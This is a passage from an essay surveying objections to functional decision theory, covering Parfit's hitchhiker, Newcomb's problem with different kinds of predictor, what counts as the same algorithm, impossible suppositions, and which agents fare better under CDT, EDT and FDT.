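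Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life with children 20, and never existing 0. Let *q* be the probability that his father made the same choice by the same theory. As an FDT agent, he values having children at 20 and not having them at 100 × (1 − *q*), so he has children if *q* is above 80%. A CDT agent with the same father treats his own existence as settled, has no children and gets 100.

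One of Schwarz's readers objected that father and son can't have faced the same choice. The son has children because his own existence depends on the answer to whether to have them. His father would have needed the same reason, which would depend on the grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason and would have stayed childless. Schwarz replied that the son only needs some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT can handle this belief without paradox. Another reader complained that the case offers FDT agents worse payoffs than CDT agents. But in Schwarz's story the FDT agent and the CDT agent both already exist, and both have a father who followed FDT.

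Schwarz asks why an FDT agent doesn't avoid this problem by supposing only that she herself is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. The father's decision would then no longer depend on the son's. The driver's forecast would still depend on the hitchhiker's decision, because it is a forecast about her, so she would still have a reason to pay. But an agent might lose her reason to cooperate with a clone, since the clone is a different agent who reasons in the same way.

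### Predictors who know only your group or your record

The driver's forecast depends on how the hitchhiker decides, but MacAskill points out that most predictions rely on other evidence. If Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both, a predictor can beat chance just by knowing where people come from. The predictor could also use their past choices, or paint the transparent box a colour they find hard to resist. An FDT agent will probably treat these as mere correlations and take both boxes, as a CDT agent would. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, because the intuition in favour of taking one box doesn't depend on how the predictor works.

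The objection is more serious for promises. Suppose a bank decides whether to lend by looking at a borrower's postcode and repayment history, without trying to predict how she will reason when the next payment is due. If FDT treats the bank's forecast as merely correlated with her decision, she has only the ordinary causal reasons to repay, such as the courts, her credit rating and, if she is impartial, the bank's loss.

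Demski suggested to MacAskill that one could accept this and take both boxes. Demski also suggests that a group may be more closely connected to the agent's reasoning than it looks. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it shapes how they choose. If a Scot in this group supposes that she would choose differently, she should perhaps suppose that the other readers would too. The share of Scots who take one box would then change by 10 percentage points. If the predictor goes by the majority, this matters only if Scots are almost evenly split. But if his chance of filling the box rises by the same 10 points when she takes one box, her expected gain is $100,000, far more than the $1,000 she gives up.

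A past record may give an FDT agent more reason to repay than her nationality does. If the borrower repaid her earlier loans by reasoning as she does now, she can see those decisions and today's as outputs of the same procedure. If that procedure returned "don't repay" now, it would have returned that before, and the bank would have turned her down. This argument works only if the occasions were alike and she decided them in the same way, so it doesn't apply to someone who has just taken up FDT, because a different procedure produced her record.

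*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the right choice depends on the predictor. On its account, an agent should take both boxes if the predictor goes by her nationality, and usually also if the predictor is a shrewd person with a good gut feeling. If the predictor simulates her, she should take one box, unless she can tell whether she is in the simulation. If she can tell, she should take one box inside the simulation and both boxes outside it.

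The verdict on the shrewd person seems too quick. Let *p* be the probability that his hunch follows her decision, and suppose that otherwise it would be the same whatever she decided. Taking one box gains her *p* × $1,000,000 on average and costs her $1,000, so it is better if *p* is above 0.1%. The same threshold applies to the hitchhiker, who faces equal stakes. But for an everyday promise, where being trusted may be worth only twice what one gives up by keeping one's word, *p* must be above 50%.

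MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line between predictors and other physical processes, where no sharp line exists. Suppose some physical process both makes people likely to take one box and puts money in the opaque box. An FDT agent takes both boxes. If the process gradually becomes more sophisticated until it counts as a predictor, at some point a tiny change makes the agent take one box instead.

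Defenders reply that any theory that picks the best option can have such switches. A penny's difference in price can change which of two hotels a traveller chooses, but only when the hotels are almost equally good, so little depends on her choice. The reply works for FDT only if dependence comes in degrees. If *p* rises smoothly, taking one box and taking both are equally good at 0.1%, where the agent switches. If dependence is all or nothing, the value of taking one box rather than both jumps from −$1,000 to $999,000.

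In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal argues that CDT gives the right answer whether the predictor relies on statistics about groups or simulates people's thoughts. If so, neither kind of predictor gives an agent a reason to prefer FDT to CDT. Neal describes a predictor who sorts people into categories, such as those with a college education and high blood pressure, and bases his predictions on what people in each category have done before. Such a predictor needs no fantastic powers, and EDT favours taking one box as long as he is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal argues that taking both boxes is rational in these cases.

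He also shows that such cases are easy to describe wrongly. In a story by Christopher Viger and colleagues, an oracle called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about the box, and EDT and CDT agree. The borrower may be in a similar position. If she knows that the bank based its prediction on her postcode, she knows the prediction before she decides whether to repay.

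Neal thinks a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating people's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation, and her choice may cause the predictor to fill the box. CDT then recommends taking one box. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and cares about the money the real person gets, taking one box gains her an average of $500,000 and costs her an average of $500. By the same reasoning, a CDT agent would pay a driver who had simulated her arrival in the city.

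Bentham's Bulldog objects that an agent can know she isn't a simulation, because we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. But if this difference affected her choice, the simulation would no longer predict it well.

Neal's two kinds of predictor leave out a third, who works out what a person will do from her reasons, without simulating her or looking up what similar people did. Programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will cooperate do this reliably, and a friend who knows how Ann thinks does it less reliably. The driver may be like the friend, and given his stakes he needs very little accuracy. In cases like this, FDT adds something to the causal reasons, provided its defenders can explain what it means for the driver's forecast to depend on Ann's decision procedure.

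### When two systems run the same algorithm

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020) is the best-known peer-reviewed account of FDT. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's account, it relies on the idea that two separate systems can compute the same function.

MacAskill doubts there is any fact about which function a physical system implements. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and leaves it out whenever ours shows one. If the sign means there what it means here, the calculator works out the sum and then gives its negative. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function as ours. MacAskill thinks that which function it computes depends on how we interpret the display. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation, so FDT would give no definite advice even when the predictor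 simulates the agent.

He adds that most theories of computation allow one physical process to run many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to mirror an agent's decision procedure, an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* avoids the question of sameness by asking whether the agent can find a translation between the two systems and use it. Write *f* for her decision procedure and *g* for the other process. They match if there is a way *φ* of relabelling inputs and a way *ψ* of relabelling outputs such that

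*g*(*φ*(*x*)) = *ψ*(*f*(*x*)).

The two calculators match, because *ψ* can add or remove the minus sign. The driver's forecast matches the hitchhiker's decision if "he expects payment" goes with "pay" and "he expects refusal" with "refuse". The post turns this into a procedure:

1. Work out what CDT recommends and how good the result would be.
2. Look for processes in the world that probably match one's own decision procedure.
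3. For each, work out how much one could gain if it followed one's decision, allowing for the chance that it doesn't.
4. Act on the most valuable match, or follow CDT if none of them helps.

Nobody has found a usable match between a person's brain and the US economy, so the agent can ignore any that might exist. The drawback is that what she should do depends on which matches she finds. The post accepts that agents with different abilities may rightly decide differently.

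It also recommends using randomised trials to test whether a predictor responds to people's decisions or to some superficial trait. For example, researchers could choose half of the driver's passengers at random and promise them a bonus for paying. If he became more willing to take those passengers, his forecasts would depend on more than their boots. But a CDT agent can accept this result, because the promise came before the forecast and helped to cause it. The trial would show that he responds to how she is disposed to decide, but not that she should take his response into account once she is in the city.

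Bentham's Bulldog thinks the problem is worst when two people merely resemble each other. It is unclear, for example, whether his brother would have decided differently if he had. If he settles this by asking what he would expect of his brother on learning his own decision, then any correlation counts, including one with a gene, and he is following an updateless form of EDT. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help, because a machine could test people for the gene in the smoking problem and harm those who have it. An agent would then have to give up smoking because of what the machine's algorithm probably did.

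The pragmatic version can avoid this result, because nobody has seen a gene change with a decision. The case of brothers is harder, because how closely one brother's choice would follow the other's is a matter of judgement, and FDT doesn't provide a rule for making it. Much ordinary trust depends on this kind of partial resemblance, since people often guess what others will do by asking what they would do themselves.

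Bentham's Bulldog also says that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT, after first wrongly naming Levinstein as the only one who does. This is some evidence against FDT, though Meacham and others have published similar ideas that don't require an account of when two algorithms are the same.

### Supposing something impossible

If an agent's procedure returns "pay", she considers refusing by supposing that it returns "refuse". But a mathematical function can't return a different output for the same input, so on the usual statement of FDT her supposition is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 equalling 7,337. Schwarz raises three problems.

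- Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT recommended refusing, the driver would have left her in the desert, but it would be equally true that he would have rescued her.
- She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while she makes the supposition. Arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so her probabilities no longer fit together.
- Nobody has explained what else she should hold fixed. If a different answer here also meant different answers to other problems, she might choose an act because of the advantages of some other act elsewhere.

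MacAskill adds that the laws of physics depend on mathematics, so a world with different arithmetic would probably have no atoms and therefore no money.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT involves impossible suppositions too, because a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision procedure stays the same. Schwarz denies this, arguing that an agent who imagines taking one box can also imagine that her procedure returned "take one box", and that most versions of CDT don't require her to suppose anything impossible.

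The philosopher Alexander Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, has a better reply, although he favours CDT. He argues that the problem arises only for an agent who is certain which procedure she uses. Suppose the winning lottery number was 17. The winning number could have been even, since a different ball might have come up, although 17 itself couldn't have been. In the same way, the hitchhiker can suppose that her procedure, whichever it is, returns "refuse", by supposing that she uses a different one. That is possible, and it still gives her a reason to pay.

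Most people can use this reading because they don't know which function describes their decisions. It isn't available to a program that can read its own code, or to someone convinced that she would follow FDT whatever it recommended. For such agents, Kocurek suggests treating an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. If the agent supposes that a statement and its negation are both true, we can take her to be using "not" in an unusual sense, while we keep its normal sense when we state the laws of probability. Her probabilities can then still be coherent. He admits that this isn't a complete theory, because it doesn't say which changes of meaning are reasonable in a given context.

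So the case for keeping human promises doesn't need impossible suppositions. But on Kocurek's reading, the hitchhiker is asking what would have happened if she had been a different sort of person, and Parfit already agrees that she would have died. He denies that this makes it rational to pay, so clarifying the supposition doesn't answer his objection.

### Which agents do better

Schwarz doubts that FDT agents really end up with more of what they want. As in the desert, the answer depends on which agents one compares, and the same reversal occurs in the other cases:

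| Case | Agents included | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | Those already in the city | $0 | −$1,000 |
| Hitchhiker | All stranded travellers | −$990,000 | −$10,990 |
| Transparent boxes | Those who see both boxes full | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Transparent boxes | All players | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Bomb (*L* = $10 million) | Those who see the bomb | −$100 | −$10,000,000 |
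| Bomb (*L* = $10 million) | Everyone the predictor studies | −$100 | Almost $0 |

Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to take into account the situations an agent gets into, as an engineer would when building an agent to do well over its lifetime. But which decision theory does best then depends on the world the agent lives in. If somebody gave CDT agents wonderful options and FDT agents terrible ones, the engineer would be wise not to choose FDT.

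MacAskill makes a similar reply to the argument about the beloved daughter. He argues that if the predictors were long dead and her parents already knew what was in the opaque boxes she would face, they should hope that she followed CDT and took both boxes every time.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. Parfit's hitchhiker is fair in this sense, because the driver doesn't care what theory the hitchhiker follows as long as she pays. A problem in which someone punishes FDT agents whatever they do is unfair. The distinction is clear enough in these two cases, but Schwarz doubts that it can be stated in general without favouring one side. A CDT agent can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control.

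Demski proposes a more exact measure, the expected value of a policy given the probabilities that define the problem before the agent observes anything. MacAskill objects that this would lead people to ignore what they learn. Suppose a woman expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tried both and prefers hummus. By her original probabilities, he says, she should choose avocado. Demski answers that even by those probabilities, the best policy is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer, so she chooses hummus. That answer works, and the measure is clear for a single agent whose choices and observations can be drawn as a tree. But a CDT agent will still ask why she should judge her act by probabilities she no longer holds.

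A defender of CDT can't always say that it at least does best once the agent is in a given situation. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* cites a case that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She predicts that the buyer will take at most one box, so at least one must contain money. A CDT agent therefore thinks one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to hold $3, expects at least $1.50 from it, and pays $1. But whichever box the agent buys contains the money only 25% of the time, so it gets 75 cents on average and loses 25 cents per purchase. An EDT agent sees this and buys nothing. The case is evidence against CDT, but it doesn't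 favour FDT over EDT.
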